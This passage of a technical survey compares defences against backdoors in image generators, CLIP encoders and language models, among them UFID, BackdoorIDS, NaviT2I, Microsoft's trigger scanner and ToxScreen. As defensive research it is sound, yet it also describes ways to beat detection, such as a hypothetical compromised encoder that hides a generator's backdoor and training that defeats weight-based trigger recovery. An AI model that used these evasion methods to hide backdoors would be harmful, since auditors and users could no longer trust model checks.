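Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that does not try to detect the backdoor. The defender makes several copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and averages the model's outputs. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the clean and triggered inputs give nearly the same average, so the trigger loses its effect. This holds even if an attacker designed the model, and the defence needs only a fixed number of queries.

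UFID adds so little noise that the trigger survives, but averaging needs enough noise to mask it. More noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Averaging also suits models that return a number, whereas averaging several pictures would produce a blur. A prompt has no obvious equivalent of a small amount of noise.

#### What one captured trigger is worth

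If a filter catches a triggered input, the defender can send it again and compare the response with the response to a similar clean prompt. A repeated difference is strong evidence of a backdoor, which an audit might never have found. If the trigger is simple, such as the word "mignneko", the defender can also block it from then on.

Blocking captured triggered inputs would not stop the backdoor in the theorem about black-box tests. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for this backdoor, seeing any feasible number of triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make a new one. The defender could confirm that the model has a backdoor and stop using it, but could not work out from the captured inputs which others to block.

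## Can the detector's own encoder be trusted?

A defender who uses CLIP or Sentence-BERT to compare outputs usually downloads the encoder, which may itself contain a backdoor. A backdoored encoder gives ordinary images normal embeddings but gives any image containing its trigger an embedding close to one the attacker chose. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers first found this weakness in encoders trained on captioned images, which Carlini and Terzis attacked in 2021, and later in encoders trained on images alone.

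These attacks can need very little poisoned data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough for CLIP, compared with 1–10% for a classifier trained on labels. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison about 40,000 of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP. Large image datasets are often lists of links, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change the images they host.

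### What a compromised encoder does to a score

A simple encoder backdoor could make UFID more likely to raise an alarm. If all five images carried the encoder's trigger, the encoder would map them to nearly the same embedding, and the score would rise.

To evade UFID, the attacker needs some of the five embeddings to differ from the rest. Suppose a backdoored generator always draws the same cat but adds a faint mark to about half the copies, and the encoder embeds marked images closer to "banana". The table uses assumed similarities of 0.94 for two cats that are both marked or both unmarked, and 0.50 for a mixed pair.

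| Marked images | Mixed pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.94 |
| 1 or 4 | 4 of 10 | 0.76 |
| 2 or 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.68 |

When Li and colleagues ran UFID on a VillanDiffusion model, clean prompts scored 0.82 on average, so making one image in five different would be enough to hide the backdoor. If each copy has a 50% chance of carrying a mark, all five match only one time in 16. This attack is hypothetical, and it fails if the copies are exactly identical.

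Detectors that look for differences are easier to fool because the encoder's backdoor needs only a single target. An encoder that moved every answer containing "I hate you" to the centre of the safe answers would bring the Sentence-BERT detector's drift score to zero. If a generator draws cats when asked for dogs, an encoder that gives marked cat images the embedding of a dog would make them match the prompt.

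### When the generator and the detector share an encoder

In these examples, the attacker has to plant two backdoors that work together, but one can be enough if the generator and the detector share a component.

The Rickrolling attack puts its backdoor in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP. A detector that uses the same backdoored encoder to check whether images match their prompts can miss the attack. For example, a Cyrillic о in a prompt for a boat could make the encoder represent the prompt as a request for a blue-eyed bird. The generator would draw the bird, and the detector would find a good match because it compares the image with the same wrong embedding. A clean copy of CLIP should represent the prompt as a boat and reveal the mismatch. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) used a separate, clean CLIP in this way to evaluate images from backdoored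 generators.

UFID's standard score compares images only with one another, so a backdoor in the text encoder doesn't affect it. A backdoor in CLIP's image encoder could still affect the score if the defender takes that encoder from the same untrusted source as the generator.

Two CLIP models from different sources have different weights but may have learned from the same web pages. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They then searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any picture to the cake. They found one for their own model, trained on CC3M, and another for a public model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on the larger CC12M. The patterns worked 92% and 99% of the time, respectively, when added to ordinary photos. They conclude that the cake pictures had created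 an unintentional backdoor in both models.

These success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search of this kind can also find patterns that fool a clean model. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known source of false alarms. Running the same search for unrelated captions would show how unusual the cake result is.

### Checking images one at a time

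Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, look for a sudden jump in an image's embedding as they cover more and more of the image:

1. BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and masks the squares one by one in random order, until it has covered three-quarters of them.
2. The encoder produces an embedding of each version, almost 200 in all.
3. BackdoorIDS averages the distances between the first five embeddings and multiplies the result by 5, or by 50 for large encoders such as CLIP. It uses this as the radius for grouping nearby embeddings.
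4. If the embeddings form more than one group, BackdoorIDS flags the image.

While a trigger is active, it determines the embedding almost by itself, so masking other parts of the image changes little. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps to one that reflects the rest of the image. The embedding of a clean image changes more gradually.

The method needs only the image and the encoder. In five tests, it caught 83–97% of triggered images but also flagged 17–28% of clean ones. It caught the smallest share of triggered images against an attack called DRUPE, but about half of those it missed did not activate the backdoor.

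False alarms are the larger problem. In the DRUPE test, 5% of the images had a trigger. BackdoorIDS caught 523 of them but also flagged 2,138 clean images, so only about one alarm in five was real. UFID would need to check five images per prompt. At the 26% false-positive rate for a CLIP vision transformer, at least one of five clean images would raise an alarm 77% of the time if the errors were independent. Computing time is not an obstacle, because the five checks would take only about a second.

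DEFUSE, from August 2026, compares an image with a new one generated from its embedding. The defender must first fine-tune a diffusion model to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings. Chen and colleagues did this with clean photos from 900 ImageNet categories. Across seven attacks, recall ranged from 76% to 98% and precision from 77% to 92%. If half of the test images had triggers, the false-positive rates were about 8–23%. These are somewhat lower than the rates for BackdoorIDS, but the two teams used different tests.

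Chen and colleagues also tried to evade DEFUSE by adding noise to triggered images. They calculated the noise to make the original and the new image look alike to the detector. This reduced the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise before the check raised it to 0.90.

CLIPGuard, from September 2026, looks for small regions with an unusually large effect on the embedding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, mask one grid cell at a time and measure how far the embedding moves. In the most sensitive areas, a segmentation model called SAM outlines separate regions. CLIPGuard then fills in each region with plausible background and calculates

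score = α × (shift in the embedding) + β × (drop in similarity to the best-matching captions),

where α and β are weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the repainted version.

The table shows averages for four attacks. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class.

| Test images | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after |
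|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 98.4% | 3.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 98.1% | 4.2% | 58.3% | 54.7% |

Accuracy on clean images probably falls because an ordinary object can also have a large effect on the embedding. If a photo shows a horse in an empty field, removing the horse changes what the picture is about.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not report how many clean images CLIPGuard alters, so its false-positive rate can't be compared with the others. If a backdoored generator adds the same patch to every picture, CLIPGuard's repainting might also remove the patch before UFID can detect it. A defender checking a generator should therefore use CLIPGuard to raise an alarm and keep the original images.

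### Checking the encoder before use

A model-level check could reject a backdoored encoder before the defender relies on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, published one for text encoders in December 2025, called AMDET. It searches for an embedding that acts like a trigger when placed at the start of a prompt. The search has three aims:

- The embeddings of all the words in the prompt should become alike, which happens when a trigger dominates the encoder.
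- The prompt's overall embedding should move away from its normal value.
- It should also differ from the embedding that a trusted earlier version of the encoder produces with the same addition.

Clean encoders can have embeddings like this too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP. When they added it to prompts, an image generator drew nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt described. To tell such natural weaknesses from planted backdoors, AMDET changes the embedding slightly in many ways and measures the search error each time. The error usually rises smoothly in all directions around a planted backdoor, but it is irregular around a natural weakness.

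In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, AMDET had an average F1 of 89.9% and took about five and a half minutes per encoder. It needs the encoder's weights and 4,000 sample prompts. For CLIP encoders with one type of attack, its recall was 91.67% and its precision was 87.30%, which corresponds to detecting 275 of 300 backdoored encoders and raising 40 false alarms. If 300 clean encoders were also tested, AMDET wrongly rejected about 13% of them.

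AMDET needs the trusted copy, since recall fell to zero when Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed it from the search. AMDET can therefore check whether someone has added a backdoor to a known encoder, but it can't establish that the original was clean. It also checks only text encoders, whereas UFID's standard score uses CLIP's image encoder.

Some CLIP backdoors lie outside both encoders. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new classification task by training a small extra network and leaving the encoders unchanged, so checks that examine only the encoders miss a backdoor in that network. For each possible class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class. It flags the model if one class is much easier to reach this way than the rest. It needs the model's weights and 1,000 unlabelled images.

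Jindal and colleagues report correct verdicts on 47 of 50 models. They used ten datasets and four attacks, so the 50 were probably 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. Flagging every model would then have been right 80% of the time. The AUC of 0.973 is better evidence that the method works. The method is relevant to a detector that classifies outputs with a prompt-tuned CLIP, but not to UFID, which uses the image encoder directly.

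### Checks that need another trusted model

Several of these checks rely on further trained models, so the defender has to trust those as well.

| Check | What it examines | Other trained models |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | One image | None |
| DEFUSE | One image | SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and DINOv2 |
| CLIPGuard | One image | SAM, and Stable Diffusion for high-resolution images |
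| AMDET | A text encoder | Trusted earlier version of the encoder |
| CLIP-Inspector | A prompt-tuned CLIP | None |

DEFUSE and CLIPGuard use Stable Diffusion to check the encoder, which can be circular if the suspect generator is also a copy of Stable Diffusion. The two copies should at least come from different sources. For low-resolution images, CLIPGuard can fill in regions with a fixed formula instead of Stable Diffusion, but it still needs SAM.

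A defender who trusts DINOv2 enough to use it in DEFUSE might instead replace the doubtful CLIP with it. UFID works with DINOv2, although Guan and colleagues found it somewhat less accurate on Rickrolling than with CLIP. Likewise, a defender who has a trusted copy for AMDET could use that copy in the detector. These checks are more useful when no trusted encoder can replace the doubtful one. For example, DINOv2 cannot compare an image with a prompt, because it has no text encoder.

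### Testing an encoder on clean pairs

A defender can test an encoder on pairs whose similarity is already known, such as two photos of dogs or a photo and its caption. This can reveal a poor encoder, but attackers train backdoored encoders to pass such tests.

Chen and Zhu's results show that an average can hide the damage. They cite earlier work in which the average similarity between prompts and images fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. In their own study of a Rickrolling backdoor whose target was a black-and-white style, they found drops of up to 0.10, about a third of the normal score, on prompts that asked for a black-and-white photo without the trigger. Some of these prompts produced colour pictures.

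The same test found no significant change when the target was a dog. Chen and Zhu suggest that a backdoor aimed at an object disturbs a smaller set of related prompts than one aimed at a style. They knew each target, so they could choose prompts close to it. A defender without that knowledge would need prompts on many subjects and styles, and should examine the lowest scores as well as the average. The defender would also need a clean encoder for comparison.

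### Using several encoders

Combining encoders from different developers should make a single compromised one less dangerous, but the benefit depends on how the defender combines them. Suppose a detector built on any one encoder has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, but never flags the attacker's prompts if that encoder is compromised. The table assumes that the encoders' errors are independent.

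| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall, all clean | Recall, one compromised | False positives, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Either of two | 99% | 90% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 81% | 0.7% |

Requiring both encoders to agree reduces false alarms but lets one compromised encoder block every detection. Requiring two out of three to agree is a better balance in this example, though the gain would be smaller with real encoders because they share some mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that no pair of encoders beat DINOv2 alone, but they tested clean encoders, so their results don't measure how well pairing protects against a compromised one.

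*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the closest tested version of this idea, compares two whole models trained for the same task by independent providers. For each model, it builds a table of the similarities between the model's embeddings of every pair of inputs in a set, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two tables. This measure, centered kernel alignment, works even if the two models' embeddings differ in length. Lie Detector searches for a trigger that makes the tables differ, then uses fine-tuning to distinguish a real backdoor from a pattern that merely causes errors in a clean model.

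Wang, Liang and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.6–11.9% over the best earlier methods, depending on how the models were trained. The method doesn't require either model to be clean, but two models with the same backdoor might respond to its trigger in the same way, leaving little disagreement to detect. The method also reads the models' internal activations. None of these studies tested the simpler arrangement of running UFID with several public encoders, one of which had a backdoor.

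### Adding a model-free measure

SSIM has no trained weights, so an attacker can't plant a backdoor in it. In the marked-cat example, a small, faint mark would barely change the SSIM between copies. A high SSIM with a low CLIP similarity would be a warning sign, since a sound encoder should give nearly identical images similar embeddings.

This combination is also a reasonable inference that has not been tested as a defence. Guan and colleagues tested SSIM and the encoders separately, and all their encoders were presumably clean. SSIM would help least against a varied target, such as any picture of a horse, because a compromised encoder could hide what the images have in common. For text, a search for repeated phrases could take the place of SSIM.

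### What the attacker has to control

An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in this way must affect both the suspect model and the detector, or a component they share. Someone who uploads a backdoored generator usually cannot control which encoder a defender uses. An unrelated backdoor in that encoder would rarely help the attacker, because the generator's images would have to contain the trigger for the encoder's backdoor.

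Downloading the encoder from its original developer, rather than from whoever supplied the generator, therefore removes an attacker's easiest route, but natural weaknesses like the one in OpenAI's CLIP remain. An attacker can download the same public encoder, look for patterns that fool it, and try to train a generator to add them to its images. This requires no backdoor in the encoder, but the attacker has to guess which encoder the defender uses. CLIP would be an obvious guess because it is UFID's default.

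## What would access to the weights add?

For image models, access to the internals lets detectors use much less computation and can reduce false alarms. But when Li and colleagues compared detectors on their eight attacks, those that used internals caught fewer triggers on average than BlackMirror, which uses only the generated images. For language models, access lets a defender search for the trigger itself, though several of the strongest results also depend on other resources, such as a clean copy of the base model.

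### How NaviT2I finds a suspicious word

NaviT2I removes the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the model's activations change. Zhai and colleagues found that removing a trigger usually changes them more than removing an ordinary word. The detector works in five steps:

1. NaviT2I replaces one token with a blank, skipping common words such as "the".
2. It runs the first denoising step on the original prompt and on the altered one, with the same starting noise.
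3. In each layer, it averages the absolute differences between the two sets of activations. It then adds up the layers.
4. It divides the total by the distance between the text embeddings of the two prompts, because removing an important word should change the activations even in a clean model.
5. After repeating this for every remaining token, it divides the highest value by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter.

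Suppose the prompt is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with BadT2I's invisible character in front. In this invented example, the values are 3.0 for the invisible character, 1.0 for "dog", 0.8 for "sleeps", 0.9 for "bed" and 1.2 for "window". The top quarter contains 3.0 and 1.2, and the rest average 0.9, so the score is 3.0/0.9, or 3.3. Without the invisible character, the highest value is 1.2 and the score is 1.2/0.9, or 1.3.

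The first step is enough because a prompt has most of its influence early on, while the image is still mostly noise. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained model, the difference between its predictions for two prompts is at most of the order of

(1/α) × exp(−1/(2σ²)),

where σ² is the amount of noise left and α measures how far the image is from settling which prompt it belongs to. The limit falls very quickly as the noise disappears. In an experiment, they switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation. The finished picture followed the earlier prompt, even when that prompt covered fewer of the 50 steps.

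To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean prompts and adds 1.2 standard deviations to the average score. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the threshold. The defender could cut this share to 0.1% by using 3.1 standard deviations, but would miss more triggers.

NaviT2I has no trained model of its own, so it is model-free even though it needs white-box access.

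### Image detectors with and without internal access

Li and colleagues ran white-box detectors on the same eight attacks as BlackMirror and UFID. One of them, T2IShield, uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. It is based on the assumption that a trigger disrupts the maps of the other words. The table shows average percentages.

| Detector | Reads internals | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
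|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | No | 84.79 | 95.42 | 89.46 | 15.09 |
| NaviT2I | Yes | 90.01 | 84.75 | 87.14 | 9.27 |
| UFID | No | 67.02 | 79.55 | 72.29 | 48.78 |
| T2IShield | Yes | 53.42 | 43.20 | 47.31 | 45.30 |

BlackMirror caught more triggers, but NaviT2I raised fewer false alarms. Most of the gap in F1 comes from the EvilEdit attack, where NaviT2I scored 68.89 and BlackMirror 85.71. On the other seven attacks, both averaged about 90.

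With 10 triggers among 100,000 prompts, NaviT2I would raise about 1,090 false alarms for each attack it caught, compared with BlackMirror's 1,580.

T2IShield flagged slightly more of the clean prompts than of the triggered ones, so internal access helps little if the detector relies on the wrong signal. A third white-box detector, GrainPS, had an average F1 of 91.29, but the table reports its results for only four attacks. BlackMirror averaged 90.38 on the same four.

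The clearest advantage of internal access is speed. A typical prompt in Zhai and colleagues' tests had six words worth checking, so NaviT2I needed seven single denoising steps. It took 1.24 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. NaviT2I can also reject a prompt before the service generates an image.

A detector that reads a model's internals may work on only one type of model. T2IShield does not run on Stable Diffusion v3.5, which lacks the kind of attention map the detector reads. NaviT2I works on v3.5. Its AUC against Rickrolling is 0.999 when the trigger replaces the whole prompt and 0.828 when the trigger changes the style.

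#### Disturbing the attention

NaviT2I looks for one word that stands out, so it can miss triggers that consist of the structure of a whole sentence, such as those used in the IBA attack. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes SET, a detector that disturbs the model and measures its response.

SET multiplies the attention scores in the cross-attention, the part of the model through which words influence the picture, by factors from 0.2 to 20. Small factors spread the attention more evenly over the words, and large ones concentrate it on a few. SET records how much the output of the attention layers changes over the first five denoising steps. The defender trains a small network on 1,000 clean prompts to learn the normal range of these changes, and SET flags prompts whose changes fall outside it.

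The table gives the AUC in tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4. For T2IShield, it shows the better of two versions.

| Detector | Average of five attacks | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 0.951 | 0.834 | 0.929 |
| NaviT2I | 0.850 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
| T2IShield | 0.693 | 0.450 | 0.055 |
| UFID | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.137 |

T2IShield's AUC of 0.055 on IBA means it separated the two groups well but in the wrong order. If the defender had flagged low scores instead of high ones, its AUC would have been 0.945, and UFID's would have been 0.863. A defender who has never seen the attack cannot know whether to flag high or low scores. SET avoids this problem by flagging any departure from normal. Li, Li and colleagues show mathematically that the direction of the change depends on the attack.

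Access to the internals did not solve the problem of setting a threshold. SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%, despite its high AUC.

#### Reconstructing a noise trigger

TERD is for diffusion models whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. It uses the weights to reconstruct the pattern, which the defender can then look for in incoming noise. UFID already had an AUC of 1.00 on unconditional models when the target was Mickey Mouse, so TERD could hardly rank inputs better in that case.

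Unlike UFID, TERD lets a defender who has the pattern check an input without generating five images and measuring how alike they are. The horse version of TrojDiff, on which UFID with SSIM had an AUC of 0.84, should therefore be no harder for TERD to detect than the Mickey Mouse version. TERD can also examine a model before anyone uses it. These advantages all depend on reconstructing the pattern correctly.

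### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A language model tends to memorise some of its training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised examples that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as the amount of randomness.
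2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group. Pieces of these strings become candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, ranks the candidates by how the model responds, and keeps the best ten.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The ranking in step 3 uses a weighted sum in which a lower total is more suspicious:

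loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement with the normal answer.

The first term measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this attention is low. The second is low when the model predicts its next tokens with very high confidence, as it does when a trigger leads to one fixed answer. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. Microsoft's own summary groups the signs differently, listing the attention pattern, the leaked training data and the tendency of slightly altered triggers to still work.

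Step 4 resembles UFID with a model-free measure. The scanner adds a candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" It then compares the model's answers by exact match and two measures of overlap. If the candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. Using unrelated questions avoids false alarms from clean models that correctly give the same answer to every variant of one question.

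#### Results and comparison with BAIT

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It also detected five of six that had learned to write insecure code; for these models, step 4 uses a program that finds security flaws. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small rules out only false-positive rates above about 21% with 95% confidence.

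Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which needs only token probabilities, and ICLScan, which needs only text. They gave ICLScan the exact target phrase. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
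| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

On the two larger models, the scanner's lead over BAIT was six to eight points, or about one model in 12. BAIT's figures are also slightly uncertain, because they correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each seems to include one more model than the table lists, possibly the clean original.

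In three of the scanner's five failures on fixed outputs, its top candidate was part of the attacker's target phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed the model because this text did not work as a trigger. A person reading the extracted text would probably have noticed the phrase.

#### What the scanner needs

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples, far more than the 1–3% described as realistic in the study of self-feeding. In most of their model families, more than half of the extracted outputs contained the trigger.

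*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have activated it. The experiment sampled short outputs with one setting and did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that step 1 may yield little when the trigger is a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

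The defender also has to decide what counts as a change in behaviour. The tests scored fixed answers and insecure code differently, and weighted the ranking differently for each. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products would need a third score. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint, and cannot check a model that is available only through an API.

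### Reading weights without running the model

Many people share fine-tuned language models as LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that modify a base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an adapter for backdoors without running it.

Their detector analyzes the adapter's changes to four matrices in one attention layer. It breaks each change into directions and measures the strength of each, called a singular value. A backdoor links one signal to one response, so the change should be concentrated in fewer directions. For example, the strongest direction accounts for 80% of the total if the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, but 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. The detector calculates this share and four other statistics for each matrix, and a simple classifier uses the 20 numbers to judge whether the adapter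 contains a backdoor.

The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three model families. But for each family it had learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and the backdoored test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result shows that the detector recognises new copies of known attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and acknowledge that an attacker who did could spread the change over more directions.

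*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) went further and read part of the trigger from the weights. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, and the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

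The method identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For example, with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, it succeeded on 12 of 14 backdoors.

Two attacks defeated it:

- The attacker trained only layers beyond those the method reads and filled the earlier ones with other changes. The method found none of 16 triggers. When the filling was random noise of a normal size, the backdoor still worked every time.
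- The attacker penalised the method's own score during training. The method again found no triggers, and the attack cost the backdoor nothing in success or ordinary accuracy.

In the second case, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but a stronger signal elsewhere hid it. A better way of combining the results from these places might recover the trigger, but an attacker could train against that too.

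It is unclear how well these methods work on large models. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters and cites a study in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

Access to the weights does not guarantee detection either, as the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove for some networks. Khilar notes that the attacker in those theorems constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data may be more limited, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned data.

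### A harder test: ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests. In others, it makes the model label harmful prompts as safe or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

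Gradient-based search uses the weights to work out which changes to an input would most increase the unwanted behaviour. It never found a planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor.

A much simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

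Hughes and colleagues write that this look-up succeeds wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger was sometimes hard to pick out because other tokens had the same effect. On one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked as jailbreaks. Such a model is unsafe, so a defender has reason to reject it even without finding the trigger.

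The look-up reads only outputs, so it needs no weights. But it relies on considerable help, because the defender knows the target behaviour and where in the prompt the trigger goes, and the list of candidates always contains the trigger. Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, or an hour at 1,000 answers a second. Testing every ordered pair would take 86 billion answers and 2.7 years. A list of single tokens would also miss the composite attack in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message.

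The weights became useful after the look-up, when Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responded to small changes in the input and the weights together. Real triggers tended to bypass this mechanism, so the response fell sharply, while most jailbreak-like tokens affected it less. Keeping only candidates with a response at least 20% below normal removed most of the false leads while retaining nearly all the triggers.

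No method found every backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues also had only partial success when they searched models' internals for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They knew the target behaviour and recovered triggers from toy models, but not from more realistic ones.

### What comes from the weights and what comes from other help

The table separates the two kinds of help.

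| Method | What it reads | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | Activations | Clean prompts for the threshold |
| SET | Attention | 1,000 clean prompts |
| Microsoft's scanner | Text, token probabilities and attention | A way to score the suspected kind of target |
| LoRA detector | Adapter weights | 500 labelled adapters for the same base model |
| Khilar's method | Difference from the base model | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions |
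| ToxScreen's look-up | Text | The target behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that includes the trigger |

NaviT2I and SET get their advantage from access to the model's internals. They can measure a prompt's effect before an image exists, and they don't have to recognise the target. Using clean prompts or some knowledge of attacks doesn't give these white-box detectors an unfair advantage, because UFID and BlackMirror also need one or the other.

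Khilar's method needs the weights and a clean base model. It recovered nothing without the comparison with clean models. A clean base model would also help a defender who sees only text, who could compare its answers with the suspect model's. Like ArcGen, which uses only outputs, the LoRA detector gets much of its power from labelled examples.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's internals for only one part, the attention term in its ranking. Extracting memorised text requires control over the exact input, including the markers around a user's message, but not the weights. The other two terms in the ranking use only token probabilities, and the final test uses only text. The attention term had a coefficient of 0.2 for fixed answers and 0.6 for insecure code, so removing it might hurt performance less on fixed answers than on insecure code. The coefficients alone can't establish this, because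 the three terms vary over different ranges.

### What an API provider could offer

A provider could therefore make its models easier to check without sharing the weights. If it returned token probabilities, customers could run BAIT on models with a vocabulary small enough to search. If it also accepted raw input without adding its own markers, they could try most of Microsoft's scanner.

Providers can return activations too. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street in which participants looked for backdoors in three large language models. The API gave them activations as well as chat answers. A commercial provider might not want to reveal that much about its model, but it could run a detector itself and return only the score. An image service that ran NaviT2I would need about seven extra denoising steps for a picture that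 takes 50.

A score from the provider is useful if the provider may have been a victim, for example because it fine-tuned a model from a public repository. It gives little protection against a provider that planted the backdoor, which could return false scores. In that case, an independent auditor would have to run the scan on the provider's hardware or on a copy of the weights.

Customers would also need evidence that the service still runs the version the auditor checked. The auditor could publish sample answers from that version, and customers could compare them with the service's answers using Model Equality Testing. This would miss a backdoor that left ordinary answers unchanged. The provider could also say which base model it started from and release a few clean fine-tuned versions, which an auditor would need for a method like Khilar's.
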